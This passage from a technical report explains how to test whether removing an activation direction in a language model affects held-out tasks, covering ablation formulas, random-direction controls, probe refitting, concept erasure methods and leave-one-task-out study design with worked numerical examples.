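# Testing whether removing an activation direction affects unseen tasks: designs, controls and statistics

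## What it means to remove a direction, and what the test asks

Removing a direction, which papers usually call directional ablation, is a way to find out what a language model uses its internal activations for. Researchers look for a pattern in these activations, which are numbers the model computes while processing text. They then delete the pattern as the model runs and measure what the model can no longer do. The arithmetic is simple, but interpreting the result is harder because almost any damage to a model's internals can lower its scores, and a pattern found in one set of questions may matter only for those questions. A more demanding test uses a task whose data played no part in finding the pattern. If deleting the pattern also lowers scores on that task, and by more than an arbitrary deletion would, there is some reason to think that the model uses the pattern more generally.

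### Activations, directions and the difference of means

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries one vector for each token through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gave the usual account of this vector, called the residual stream, in which every layer reads the vector and adds its output to it. The activation at layer 20 is therefore the sum of the token's initial embedding and the outputs of the first 20 layers. Some of these outputs use only a few of the hundreds or thousands of independent directions available. *Talking Heads*, an analysis of two language models, reports that the models write features into these small sets of directions, called low-rank subspaces, and that later layers read them from there.

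A direction is a unit vector v in the same space. The dot product h·v is the component of an activation h along v.

The most common way to fit a direction is to take the difference between two averages. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (Jalal-Kamali, 2026) used 100 prompts on which Llama 3.3 70B sometimes answered and sometimes asked a clarifying question. It recorded the activation at the last token of each prompt, averaged over the prompts that led to a clarifying question, subtracted the average over the others, and scaled the result to length one. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (Aamir and Bin Adil, 2026) fitted a direction for giving up a correct answer when a user objects. It computed the difference within each question and then averaged across questions, because a pooled difference might have separated easy questions from hard ones.

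The direction could instead be the weight vector of a probe, a simple classifier trained to tell the two sets apart, but this vector need not point along the difference of means. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) gives the probe's weights in linear discriminant analysis as w = Σ⁻¹δ, where δ is the difference of means and Σ is the covariance of the activations within each set. If δ = (3, 4) and the activations within each set vary independently, with variance 4 along the first axis and 1 along the second, then w = (0.75, 4), which lies almost along the second axis. The first axis gets little weight because it is noisier, which is appropriate for classification, although the sets differ there too. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, compared the two kinds of direction for true and false statements and found them about equally accurate as classifiers,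 but the difference of means had more influence on the model's output. The difference of means was also more stable when Jalal-Kamali fitted directions on two halves of his prompts. The two differences of means had a cosine similarity of 0.82, compared with 0.29 for directions from a regularized regression with about the same accuracy.

### The removal formulas

Removal subtracts from each activation its component along v:

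h' = h − (h·v)v

Suppose a stream has three dimensions, and the two sets of prompts have mean activations (5, 5, 1) and (2, 1, 1). The difference is (3, 4, 0), which has length 5, so v = (0.6, 0.8, 0). A prompt from the first set has the activation h = (5, 5, 2). Its component along v is h·v = 3 + 4 = 7, and removal gives (5, 5, 2) − (4.2, 5.6, 0) = (0.8, −0.6, 2). A prompt from the second set has the activation (2, 1, 2), whose component along v is 2. Removal also turns this activation into (0.8, −0.6, 2), so the two can no longer be told apart.

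Removing v always makes the two means coincide, although individual prompts will rarely coincide exactly. The difference of means δ is parallel to v by construction, so δ − (δ·v)v = 0. This is a good reason to prefer the difference of means for removal, since removing the probe's direction in the previous example would leave 44 percent of the length of δ.

The guarantee holds only for the data that supplied δ. On another task the two sets will differ along some other vector, and if its cosine with v is c, removal leaves a fraction √(1 − c²) of it. Even a cosine of 0.82, the figure for Jalal-Kamali's two halves of one set of prompts, leaves 57 percent. (Part of that mismatch is presumably sampling noise, with so few prompts in each half.)

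To remove several directions at once, researchers first replace them with an orthonormal basis v₁, …, vₖ, in which every vector has length one and is perpendicular to the rest. With V as the matrix that has these vectors as columns, the rank-k formula is

h' = h − (h·v₁)v₁ − … − (h·vₖ)vₖ = h − VVᵀh

The basis has to be orthonormal because subtracting the components along overlapping directions separately would remove their shared part twice. Let the second learned direction be u = (0, 1, 0), which has a dot product of 0.8 with v. Subtracting the components of h = (5, 5, 2) along v and u separately gives (0.8, −5.6, 2), which has a large negative component along u. The part of u perpendicular to v, scaled to length one, is (−0.8, 0.6, 0). Subtracting the components of h along v and this vector instead gives (0, 0, 2), which has no component along v or u.

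### Zero or the mean

The formulas so far set the component along v to zero. The mean-preserving form sets it to its average value, where m is the mean activation over some reference set of prompts:

h' = h − ((h − m)·v)v

In the example, let m be the midpoint of the two means, (3.5, 3, 1), so that m·v = 4.5. The first prompt's component drops from 7 to 4.5 and the second's rises from 2 to 4.5, and both prompts end at (3.5, 3, 2), where they are again indistinguishable. The two forms differ only by the constant vector (m·v)v, so they delete the same information. However, zero removal moves both prompts to a region where neither set has activations, while the mean-preserving form moves them between the two sets. Riemenschneider and Frank (2026), in *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry*, used the rank-8 version, h' = h − BBᵀ(h − m), with an orthonormal basis B.

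Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) had already faced the choice of constant in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, a study of image classifiers. They defined a single direction as the activation of one unit or of a linear combination of units, and they ablated individual units or whole feature maps by clamping them to a fixed value. In convolutional networks, clamping to the mean did more harm than clamping to zero, so they used zero throughout. How selectively a unit responded to one class poorly predicted the damage from ablating it, and in one set of networks the correlation was negative (−0.43). Removal is therefore worth testing, because a direction that is easy to read may not be one the network depends on.

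In transformers, mean ablation is usually thought to disrupt the model less than zero ablation, the reverse of what Morcos and colleagues found. According to *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024), zero is an arbitrary value that can push a model far from its usual activations, whereas the mean removes what varies across the reference prompts and keeps what is constant. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) reports that more components had to stay in the model to keep its performance under zero ablation than under mean ablation. These findings may not conflict with those of Morcos and colleagues, whose networks used units that output zero when inactive. Zero was therefore an ordinary value for those units, but it need not be one along an arbitrary direction in a residual stream. This explanation is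 a guess, so it is safer to run both ablations, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) does for whole components.

If the mean-preserving form takes m from the fitting tasks, and a held-out task has a different average along v, the removal also shifts every activation on that task by the difference between the two averages.

### One layer or all of them

Suppose researchers remove v from the stream at layer 40 of an 80-layer model. Layer 41 receives an activation with no component along v, but the output it adds to the stream may have one. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) shows that, in residual networks generally, lasting removal requires a projection at every later layer. Attention can also bring the removed information in from another token's position.

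Most later work follows the procedure of Arditi and colleagues (2024), which removes the direction at every layer. Jalal-Kamali took his direction from layer 40 and projected it out at all 80 layers. Aamir and Bin Adil removed theirs at the input, middle and final output of each layer.

Removing a direction at every layer makes the result harder to interpret, because a vector that carries one property at layer 40 may carry something else at layer 5, and the procedure deletes that too. If accuracy falls after removal at a single layer, the later layers did not compensate for the loss. A fall after removal at all layers shows only that the model needed something along v in at least one of them. Either result can be useful, but a control direction has to undergo exactly the same treatment as the learned one, at the same layers and token positions.

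### Removing and adding

Many studies add a multiple of the direction, h' = h + αv, instead of removing it. Adding moves every activation by the same amount and so preserves the differences between prompts at that layer, while removal moves each activation by a different amount and eliminates the differences along v. Subtracting a fixed vector is also addition, with a negative α. When *MURANO* (2026) replicated the truth direction of Marks and Tegmark, adding it to false statements closed 0.88 of the gap between the model's scores for true and false, and subtracting it from true ones closed 0.98. Both results measure the effect of adding a fixed vector, so they don't show what removing the direction would do.

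Jalal-Kamali tested both steering along a direction and removing it. As α went from −12 to +12, the share of test prompts that drew a clarifying question rose from 0 to 86 percent. Removing the direction cut the number of clarifying questions from 21 of 50 to 9 in one half of the data and from 23 of 50 to 5 in the other, while removing a random direction gave 19 and 23. The first experiment shows that steering along v can produce the behavior, and the second shows that the model used v even without steering.

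The first does not imply the second. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) gives a small counterexample, a two-layer circuit in which adding the difference of means flips the decision by switching on a unit that natural inputs of the class never activate. The flip disappears when the altered activation is moved back among the natural ones. Adding a direction can therefore work through a pathway that the model does not ordinarily use. Zero removal raises a milder version of the same concern, which is another reason to try the mean-preserving form.

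### The excess drop

Jalal-Kamali tested removal on questions kept out of the fitting, as did Aamir and Bin Adil, but these were new questions of the same kind. Testing on a held-out task is stricter. It measures the excess drop, which is the accuracy lost by removing the learned direction minus the average accuracy lost by removing control directions.

Take an invented study, with numbers chosen for the arithmetic. A model has a residual stream of width 4,096. There are five tasks, A to E, each with 100 four-option questions. The researchers fit a direction on tasks B to E, then remove it while the model answers task A. Accuracy on A is 62 of 100 with no removal and 55 after removal of the learned direction. After removal of random directions it averages 61. (They average over several because, as *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (2023) warns, a single random draw can mislead.)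 Then

excess drop = (62 − 55) − (62 − 61) = 7 − 1 = 6 points

The starting accuracy cancels, so the same figure comes from 61 − 55.

Accuracy after removal isn't enough to show whether removing the direction affected performance. A score of 55% is far above the 25% expected from guessing, but the model could have scored 80% before the removal, or the same 55%.

The raw drop of 7 is nearly right in this example, but in real data a raw drop can be badly wrong. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) removed grammatical properties from BERT, an early language model, by training a series of classifiers and projecting out the directions each one found. As a control, it removed the same number of random directions. Word prediction accuracy was 94.1 percent before any removal.

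| Property | Directions removed | Accuracy after random removal | Accuracy after learned removal | Raw drop | Excess drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntactic dependencies | 738 | 12.3 | 7.1 | 87.1 | 5.3 |
| Fine-grained parts of speech | 585 | 56.5 | 12.3 | 81.8 | 44.2 |
| Coarse parts of speech | 264 | 89.7 | 61.9 | 32.2 | 27.7 |

Syntactic dependencies rank first by raw drop but last by excess drop, because deleting 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions ruins word prediction whichever dimensions they are. Their excess drop of 5.3 points doesn't show that dependencies matter little, since random removal had left only 12.3 points to lose and no property could have scored higher than that. When the controls have already destroyed the task, the excess drop is weak evidence of how much a property matters.

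In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) reran the dependency experiment. Accuracy was 8.7 percent after the learned removal and 4.7 percent after the random one, so the excess was −4 points. They then used directions from class means, which took 41 projections instead of the 779 needed with classifiers. The raw drop in accuracy shrank from 85 points to 15, and the excess rose to 14 points.

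The random-direction control is needed even when only a few directions are removed. Riemenschneider and Frank trained small transformers on arithmetic and removed random rank-8 subspaces from the final residual stream. Addition accuracy fell by 0.1 points on average in models that had learned only addition, but by 23 points in models of the same architecture that had also learned to pick the larger of two numbers. A control drop measured on one model therefore does not predict the drop in another, even at equal width and rank. Activations also vary by different amounts along random and learned directions, so some studies match the two for energy.

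## Checking that the information was removed

The excess drop doesn't show whether the removal erased the information about the property that researchers associate with the direction. Suppose the researchers in the invented study believe that their direction carries the model's confidence in its answer. Accuracy on task A falls by 6 points more than under the controls, and they conclude that the model needs to represent its confidence to do the task. If accuracy had stayed the same, they would have concluded that the model doesn't need to. Both conclusions assume that the information about confidence was gone, but another part of the same activation may still hold it.

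### Two copies of one property

Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, gives a minimal example. Let a property y be either +1 or −1, and let the activation hold it twice, so that h = (y, y). A probe that relies on the first coordinate has the direction v = (1, 0), and removing v gives

h' = (y, y) − y(1, 0) = (0, y)

The old probe now gets the same input every time, but a new probe trained on h' can recover y perfectly from the second coordinate. If the model's later layers use the first coordinate, accuracy on a task that depends on y drops sharply, although y is still in h'. If they use the second, accuracy doesn't change, even if every answer depends on y.

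The difference of means in this example points along (1, 1), so removing it would have deleted both copies. The problem therefore comes from the direction the probe learned, and real probes often learn a direction that similarly differs from the difference of means. In the earlier example, removing the probe's direction left 44 percent of δ. If the activations follow a normal distribution and the two sets are equally large, the best linear classifier scores 98 percent before that removal and still scores 71 percent after it. A real residual stream has hundreds or thousands of dimensions that can hold further copies, so a new probe's accuracy may fall much less than this.

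### Refitting the probe

The check is to train a new probe on the altered activations, at the same layer and by the same procedure. Jiang did this with small models trained to track a state through a sequence. In Parity, the state is whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. In S₃, it is which of six possible orders three objects are in after a series of swaps and rotations. In Dyck-2, it is the number of brackets still open, from 0 to 10. The models were a transformer, two older recurrent networks (LSTM and GRU), and Mamba and Mamba-2, which also update a recurrent state. All had four layers and a width of 128, and Jiang trained each from four random seeds.

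The new probes recovered the original accuracy. For the transformer on Dyck-2, accuracy at the first layer was 1.000 both before and after removal. For Mamba on Parity, accuracy at the last layer went from 0.987 to 0.988. Removing every direction that a probe used, rather than one, did not change this result. Across 60 combinations of task, model and seed, 58 stayed within 0.02 of their starting accuracy after one direction was removed, and both exceptions were Mamba on Parity.

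The models' own performance, meanwhile, varied a great deal. Removing the probe's direction cost close to a third of task accuracy on Dyck-2, but at most 4.9 percent on Parity and S₃. Without the refit, someone could have concluded that the models need the state for one task and not for the others. (The contrast may be less clean than this, since an appendix gives drops of 19 and 32 percent for Mamba and the transformer on Parity.)

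The check works only if the probe and the removal act on the same vector. Two mismatches are easy to make and produce no error message. The first occurs in Mamba, where a block returns its own output and the incoming residual stream separately, and the stream after the block is their sum. Jiang found that using the incoming stream alone gives a vector that differs from the correct one by 31 percent of its length in the middle of the network and by over 90 percent at either end. The second occurs in Pythia, a family of transformers, where the last vector in the standard list of hidden states is taken after the final normalization, but an intervention on the last block acts before it.

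### Removing directions until no probe works

Iterative nullspace projection, which Ravfogel and colleagues introduced in 2020, turns the refit check into a method of removal:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the property from the activations.
2. Project the probe's direction out of every activation.
3. Train a new probe on what remains.
4. Repeat until a new probe does no better than always guessing the most common class.

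When h = (y, y) and the probe uses one coordinate at a time, this procedure takes two rounds and deletes the whole plane. In general, the deleted directions span a subspace, which researchers can then remove from the model's activations as it runs.

Elazar and colleagues used amnesic probing to measure how this removal changes BERT's behavior. They stopped removing directions when the probe's accuracy came within one point of always guessing the most common class. To test whether they had removed more than the intended property, they attached a vector encoding the correct label to each altered activation and retrained the layers after it. Word prediction accuracy recovered to 97.3 percent for coarse parts of speech, slightly above the original 94.1 because of the extra training. It recovered to only 73.8 percent for syntactic dependencies, so the procedure must have removed other useful information.

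Later layers can also recover information that a probe at the edited layer no longer finds. When Elazar and colleagues removed coarse parts of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on the following layers scored only 6 to 13 points below normal. After removal from a layer in the second half of the network, they scored 17 to 46 points below. After the early removals, the following layers had rebuilt much of the property from what remained, so researchers who remove a direction at one layer should also refit the probe at later layers.

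Jiang used nullspace projection on the small models and on two pretrained ones, Mamba-130M and Pythia-160M, after fine-tuning them on the tasks. The procedure could remove up to 100 directions from the small models and up to 256 from the pretrained ones, whose width is 768. Jiang reports the damage as a share of the accuracy above chance:

relative drop = (accuracy before − accuracy after) / (accuracy before − chance)

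In the invented study this is (62 − 55) / (62 − 25), or 0.19. The results below are for the pretrained models, averaged over four seeds.

| Task | Model | New probe's accuracy after erasure | Chance | Relative drop, learned subspace | Relative drop, random subspace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | Pythia-160M | 0.538 | 0.500 | 0.713 | 0.024 |
| Parity | Mamba-130M | 0.635 | 0.500 | 0.886 | 0.013 |
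| Dyck-2 | Pythia-160M | 0.420 | 0.091 | 0.918 | 0.418 |
| Dyck-2 | Mamba-130M | 0.492 | 0.091 | 0.713 | 0.103 |

On Parity, removing the single probe direction had lowered Pythia's performance by 3.6 percent and barely affected Mamba's. Erasing the subspace removed 0.71 of Pythia's accuracy above chance and 0.89 of Mamba's, while erasing random subspaces of equal rank removed less than 0.03. The comparison is harder to interpret on Dyck-2, because removing 256 random directions, a third of the layer's dimensions, removed 0.418 of Pythia's accuracy above chance.

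The small models show the same pattern. Erasure lowered scores by 0.78 to 0.98 in nine of the ten pairings of a model with Parity or S₃, while erasing random subspaces lowered them by at most 0.039. On Dyck-2, the procedure reached its limit of 100 directions out of 128, and the random control lowered scores by 0.31 to 0.64. Jiang therefore also compared the two at 32 directions, where erasing the learned subspace lowered the transformer's score by 0.83 and erasing the random one lowered it by 0.04.

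The pretrained results call for caution because only 4 of the 16 runs got the probe down to chance before reaching the limit of 256 directions. Jiang treats the drops as lower bounds on the drop that complete erasure would cause, which is reasonable, but most of these runs fail the check that Jiang applies to single directions. Strictly, we can't conclude from their large drops that the model needs the state. Pythia on Parity comes closest to passing, with new probes at 0.538, although its drop varied widely between seeds (a standard deviation of 0.35).

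The other reason is that the erased property was the answer to the task. Most of the Parity and S₃ erasures were in the last few layers, where little computation remains before the output, so a large drop is not surprising once the answer is no longer linearly readable. The result may not carry over to benchmark studies, which usually test a less direct property, such as confidence or truth.

Jiang found only one run in which the procedure completely erased the information without reducing the model's accuracy. In this run, a four-layer Mamba trained on Parity, the procedure removed 23 directions and the new probe's score fell to 0.514. The erasure was at the last layer, so the answer must still have been in the activation in a form that the probe could not detect.

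### Erasure in one step

Nullspace projection can remove far more directions than necessary. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, repeated the part-of-speech experiment on BERT. Twenty rounds of nullspace projection removed 360 directions, and a probe still did better than guessing the most common tag. Their method, least-squares concept erasure, removed 17 directions and left no part-of-speech information that a linear probe could use.

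A linear probe can do no better than a constant guess exactly when every class has the same mean activation. The probe's average output over a class equals its output at the class mean, so if the means are equal, its average output is the same for every class. For the usual (convex) losses, variation around that average cannot reduce the loss.

For a property with two classes, removing the difference-of-means direction makes the class means equal, so the removal always passes the refit check on the data used for fitting. Jiang's criticism of directions taken from probes therefore applies less to difference-of-means directions.

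For two classes, the LEACE formula reduces to

h' = h − δ (w·(h − m)) / (w·δ), with w = Σ⁻¹δ

where m is the overall mean and Σ the covariance of the activations. The formula measures each activation along the probe's vector w but subtracts along the difference of means δ. This removes all of δ while disturbing the rest of the activation as little as possible. With δ = (3, 4) and variances of 4 and 1, the mean squared change within each set is 1.37, compared with 2.08 for ordinary projection along δ. The two methods coincide when the activations have mean zero and vary equally and independently in every direction, as *MidSteer* (2026) proves.

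The choice of erasure method can greatly change the measured effect. Belrose and colleagues erased part-of-speech information at every layer of several language models. They worked from the first layer to the last, fitting each erasure on activations already changed by the earlier ones, since erasures fitted on the intact model might not remove everything. They then measured prediction loss in bits per byte of text. LLaMA 7B's loss was 0.69 both before the intervention and after random subspaces of the same rank were removed. LEACE raised the loss to 1.73, while an orthogonal projection with the same guarantee of linear erasure raised it to 3.24, an increase about two and a half times as large. So even when an erasure passes the refit check, the size of the performance drop does not measure how much the model needs the property.

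The theorem also guarantees less than it may seem to. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that even when two classes have equal means, a linear score can still rank one above the other better than chance. Suppose class A has the value −1 nine times in ten and +9 otherwise, while class B has +1 nine times in ten and −9 otherwise. Both average zero, so logistic regression detects no difference, but a cutoff at zero classifies 90 percent of cases correctly. Nonlinear information can survive too. Belrose and colleagues suspect that no method can remove it in general without destroying other information, unless researchers know in detail how the data were generated.

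### When the guarantee does not carry over

On a held-out task, the class means can still differ after removal. Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues (2026) provide a useful test of this in *Beyond Accuracy*, although they designed it to find out whether researchers could remove the language of a math problem from a model's activations. For four open-weight models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, they fitted subspaces on 7,500 competition problems in eleven languages, then removed those subspaces from activations on 250 grade-school problems in the same languages.

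One of their methods built the subspace from the mean activation for each language. Eleven means differ along at most ten directions, so removing all ten makes the means coincide on the competition problems. By the theorem, a linear probe should then do no better than guessing the language on those problems. On the grade-school problems, Punglia and colleagues compared a frozen probe, trained before removal, with one retrained afterwards. Guessing among the eleven languages would give about 9 percent accuracy.

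| Model | Frozen probe, language subspace | Retrained probe, language subspace | Frozen probe, high-variance directions | Frozen probe, random subspace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.357 | 1.000 | 0.364 | 1.000 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.243 | 1.000 | 0.186 | 1.000 |
| R1-Distill-7B | 0.946 | 1.000 | 0.992 | 1.000 |
| GLM-Z1-9B | 0.337 | 1.000 | 0.291 | 1.000 |

All the subspaces in the table had rank 10. The frozen probes suggest that removal worked in three of the four models, but the retrained probes identified the language perfectly in all four. Their accuracy never fell below 0.997 at any layer, rank or strength tested. At the layers where the language subspace captured the least, it captured only 24 to 45 percent of the squared difference between translations of the grade-school problems, leaving plenty for a new probe to use.

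Removing the ten or so directions along which activations vary most, found without any language labels, disrupted the frozen probe about as much as removing the language subspace. Random subspaces of equal rank were too weak a control to reveal this, since removing them left the probe at 1.000. A frozen probe that fails after removal is therefore weak evidence both that the information has gone and that the subspace is specific to it.

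These probes were each applied to a single layer and did not test whether the model used the surviving information. In a separate experiment on Qwen2.5, Punglia and colleagues weakened the language component in the middle layers and amplified it in the later ones while the model processed the prompt. The most accurate setting raised accuracy from 62.8 to 65.8 percent, but the share of responses in the requested language fell from 99.8 to 80.6 percent, and the share that were both correct and in that language fell from 62.6 to 53.8 percent. Measuring only accuracy would have suggested that language information had been interfering with the math.

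Pooling several tasks can also hide information. If a property shifts activations by +2 along some axis in one task and by −2 in another of equal size, the pooled class means are equal and the axis looks uninformative, even though it separates the classes within each task. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* distinguishes erasing a property overall from erasing it within each part of the data. In a leave-one-task-out study, the new probe therefore has to be trained and cross-validated on the held-out task itself. With only 100 questions, the probe can detect remaining information only if it is strong, because an accuracy of 50 percent has a standard error of 5 percentage points.

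### Effects through a dormant pathway

Other interventions besides adding a direction can also change the output through a route that the model does not normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2023) describes this problem for activation patching, in which researchers run the model on one input and replace part of its activation with the corresponding part from another input. To patch a direction, they replace only the component along v.

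Patching along a direction can mislead, as a small example shows. Suppose the first coordinate of an activation equals y, but the later layers do not use it because the model gets y from elsewhere. The second coordinate is zero on all ordinary inputs, but changing it would affect the later layers. Let v = (1, 1)/√2. Patching the component along v from an input with activation (1, 0) into one with (−1, 0) gives (0, 1). The second coordinate is now 1, which may flip the output and make it look as if the model normally gets y from v.

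Removing v can also switch on the second coordinate, since it turns (1, 0) into (0.5, −0.5). Removing the difference of means instead would avoid the problem here, because it points along the first coordinate alone. The risk is greater when researchers search for the direction that changes the output most, because that search favors directions that include the dormant coordinate.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that the formal definition of an illusion is too broad. They show that it also covers intuitive and desirable explanations, so a test based on it can reject explanations that Makelov and colleagues accept. They attribute the illusions found in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their subspaces. The disagreement is mostly about which explanations count as illusions.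 It doesn't rule out the mechanism in the example above, so interpreting a large drop after removal still requires some evidence that the direction was active on ordinary inputs.

### What removing one direction still tests

If the intervention has not activated a dormant pathway, removing a single direction tests whether the model's behavior depends on that particular linear format. In the example of h = (y, y), a collapse after removing the first coordinate shows that the later layers read y from there. They might still be able to do the task using only the second coordinate if they were trained to use it. An excess drop of 6 points on task A can be evidence that the model uses v on that task even if a new probe still finds the property. The claim that the model needs the property also requires that the new probe fail to find it.

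A drop near zero is less informative, and it can depend on the layer. Jiang removed the probe's direction at each layer of the pretrained Mamba on Dyck-2. The probe was most accurate at the last layer (99.0 percent), where removal eliminated 0.7 percent of the accuracy above chance. Removal four layers earlier eliminated 46 percent. A study that intervened only at the layer where its probe was most accurate would have found almost no effect.

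## How a leave-one-task-out test is built

The effect of removing a direction can depend heavily on the layer, so researchers have good reason to try several. But if they pick the layer where removal does the most damage on task A and then report that damage, they are testing the intervention on a task they used to choose it. A leave-one-task-out test prevents this because researchers make every choice using only the other tasks.

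### Levels of unseen data

The weakest test uses new questions from the same task. Jalal-Kamali tested removal this way by fitting on one half of his prompts and testing on the other, then swapping the halves. *LangFIR* (2026) identified language-specific features on 100 text samples per language and measured the effect of removing them on 100 others. An effect on new questions shows that the direction does not depend on the particular questions used to find it, but it could still depend on their topic or format.

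Rewording the questions tests whether the effect of removing a direction depends on their format. A direction fitted on questions with options A to D might mostly encode the letter of the answer. If removing it harms performance as much when the options are numbered 1 to 4, the letters can't explain the harm.

A new dataset for the same skill also changes who wrote the questions and how hard they are. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) trained a probe to predict correct answers on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and tested it on the much harder problems of OlympiadBench, then did the reverse. Success on this kind of test supports a claim about a skill, such as mathematics, rather than one dataset.

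Success on a new task supports the claim that the direction matters beyond the skills used to find it. The claim should not extend far beyond the kinds of task in the study, since five multiple-choice benchmarks, for example, provide little evidence about essay writing.

The order is only rough, because a new task may share its prompt format with the fitting tasks. Testing on that task then gives less evidence about format than testing on reworded versions of the old questions.

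In *DiMaS*, Khayatan, Meziane and colleagues (2026) studied models that control robots. They learned an intervention that slows the robot's arm, then tested it on new starting positions, on other tasks from the same suite, and on a different suite. The arm slowed in every test, though less reliably on the most varied suite. They say most steering evaluations on this benchmark use only new starting positions.

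### The procedure

Leaving out one task at a time is an established method elsewhere. *GenFAR* (2026), a study of brain scans, did it for 17 prediction tasks. For removal, the steps are:

1. Define the tasks, and group any that are closely related, before looking at results.
2. Set one task aside.
3. For each candidate layer, rank and strength, fit the direction on all but one of the remaining tasks and measure the excess drop on that one. Repeat until each remaining task has had its turn, and keep the setting with the largest average.
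4. Fit the direction again on all the remaining tasks, using that setting.
5. Freeze the direction and everything else that affects the score, including the token positions, the prompt format and the scoring rule.
6. Build the control directions from the same tasks by the same steps.
7. Score the task set aside with no removal, with the learned direction removed, and with each control removed.
8. Return to step 2 until each task has been set aside once.

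The removal strength s is the fraction of the component along v that is deleted. The edited activation is h' = h − s(h·v)v, so s = 1 is full removal. Step 3 uses the excess drop because the raw drop would favor layers where any deletion does damage.

In the invented study, suppose the researchers set task A aside and want a direction for the model's confidence. Within each of tasks B to E, they compare the 50 questions on which the model gave its chosen option the highest probability with the other 50. They then average the four differences of means. (A single cutoff for all 400 questions could put most of an easy task in the confident half, and the direction would then partly separate tasks.)

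They consider three layers at ranks 1 and 2, always with full removal. Testing these six settings on four inner tasks takes 24 fits. For layer 16 at rank 1, the excess drops on B, C, D and E are 4, 7, 6 and 3 points, and their average of 5 is the highest of the six settings. They refit the direction at layer 16 on all four tasks and draw the random controls for that layer and rank. They run task A only after this, and get the excess drop of 6 points calculated earlier in this report.

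Next, the researchers set task B aside and make all the choices again. They may choose a different layer, which is fine. The fits take little compute because researchers can store the activations, but step 3 also requires running the model with each candidate direction and its controls removed.

### How the held-out task leaks in

Choosing the layer on the test task can make an effect appear where none exists. Suppose none of the six settings has a real effect, and chance alone makes each measured drop vary with a standard deviation of 3 points. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the largest of the six drops will average 3.8 points. Neighboring layers give similar results, so the real inflation would be smaller, but a study that searches 80 layers has many more chances to find a large drop.

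Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, show how much the choice of layer can matter. They trained probes to detect unanswerable questions and fixed in advance a rule for what would count as poor transfer between datasets. When they used the layer with the best average within-dataset performance across all the datasets, including the test ones, four of six models transferred poorly by that rule. When they chose the layer from the training dataset alone, all six did. They also reported scores at the layer that worked best on the held-out data, which they labeled as optimistic upper bounds. Choosing the layer that way could only make transfer look better, so it could not explain their finding that some transfer was weak. But if a removal study chooses its layer that way and reports an effect, the bias favors its conclusion.

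The inner split in step 3 closes this leak for the layer, rank and strength. A simpler alternative is to divide each fitting dataset. In *You Only Pass Once*, Luo, He and colleagues (2026) fitted a direction on 1,200 questions, chose the layer on another 800 and tested on 2,000 more. When they applied the direction to a new dataset, they took only the score cutoff from that dataset, setting it to the median score on unlabeled questions. A removal study could similarly compute the mean m from the held-out task's questions without using their answers, but it should report this because the intervention then depends on data from the test task.

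Duplicate questions are easier to overlook. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained probes on 18 datasets to tell malicious prompts from harmless ones, and an audit found that 10.5 percent of prompts were exact duplicates across datasets. Leaving out a dataset doesn't remove copies of its questions from the others, so researchers need to delete the duplicates before splitting the tasks, as Kamiński and colleagues did.

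Two datasets can also come from the same source without sharing exact questions. Two of the four that Luo and colleagues used are a curated and a full version of MuSiQue, a set of questions that require several facts. A small network that judges whether a passage contains the answer was 75 percent accurate on the curated version after training on the full one, but only 59 to 62 percent accurate after training on either of the unrelated datasets. The gain was much smaller for their difference-of-means direction, which was 78 percent accurate using the full version and 74 to 76 percent using the unrelated datasets. Some of the network's gain may arise because the two versions require a similar skill, rather than because they share a source, but in either case the curated version is not a new task.

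Shared construction can have the same effect. Kamiński and colleagues used two datasets of questions that nobody can answer, and both took their answerable questions from ordinary trivia sets. A classifier that used only the words transferred between them with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.91. (AUROC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.) Running such a classifier is an easy way to detect the problem.

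Leakage through shared prompt templates and answer letters is the hardest to remove. In *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026), probes predicted how well language learners wrote, but the exam topic often correlated with the learner's level, so a probe could use the topic instead. Leaving out a whole collection of texts lowered the test score because the shortcut stopped working on the held-out collection, but the shortcut remained in the training data.

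If all five tasks share a template that labels the options A to D, and the learned direction partly encodes the letter, removing that direction will lower accuracy on the held-out task too. Leaving out a task cannot reveal this problem because the letters appear in every fold. Researchers should shuffle the options so that each letter is equally common in both classes used to fit the direction, and use different labels or instructions for the held-out task.

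### Leaving out a whole family

Fomin's results show why step 1 groups related tasks. For Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary cross-validation, which puts questions from every dataset in every fold, gave an AUROC of 0.996, while leaving out one dataset at a time gave 0.912. Before running the leave-one-out test, Fomin merged two datasets of password-extraction attempts because they used the same system prompt.

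Two other datasets both consisted of direct harmful requests, and their activations were close together. When Fomin left out one and kept the other in training, the probe detected 71.1 percent of the requests. When he left out both, it detected 44.6 percent. The 71.1 percent therefore mostly measured generalization to a new dataset of the same kind. Leaving out related datasets does not always lower the score. On one dataset of malicious emails, it raised accuracy by 9.9 points.

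If tasks A and B in the invented study were both arithmetic, the researchers would set both aside, fit on C, D and E, and score A and B separately. They would then have four folds instead of five, and the fold that holds out A and B would have less data for fitting. They should group the tasks by subject before seeing the results, since grouping them afterwards would be another way of tuning on the test data.

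### Each fold has its own direction

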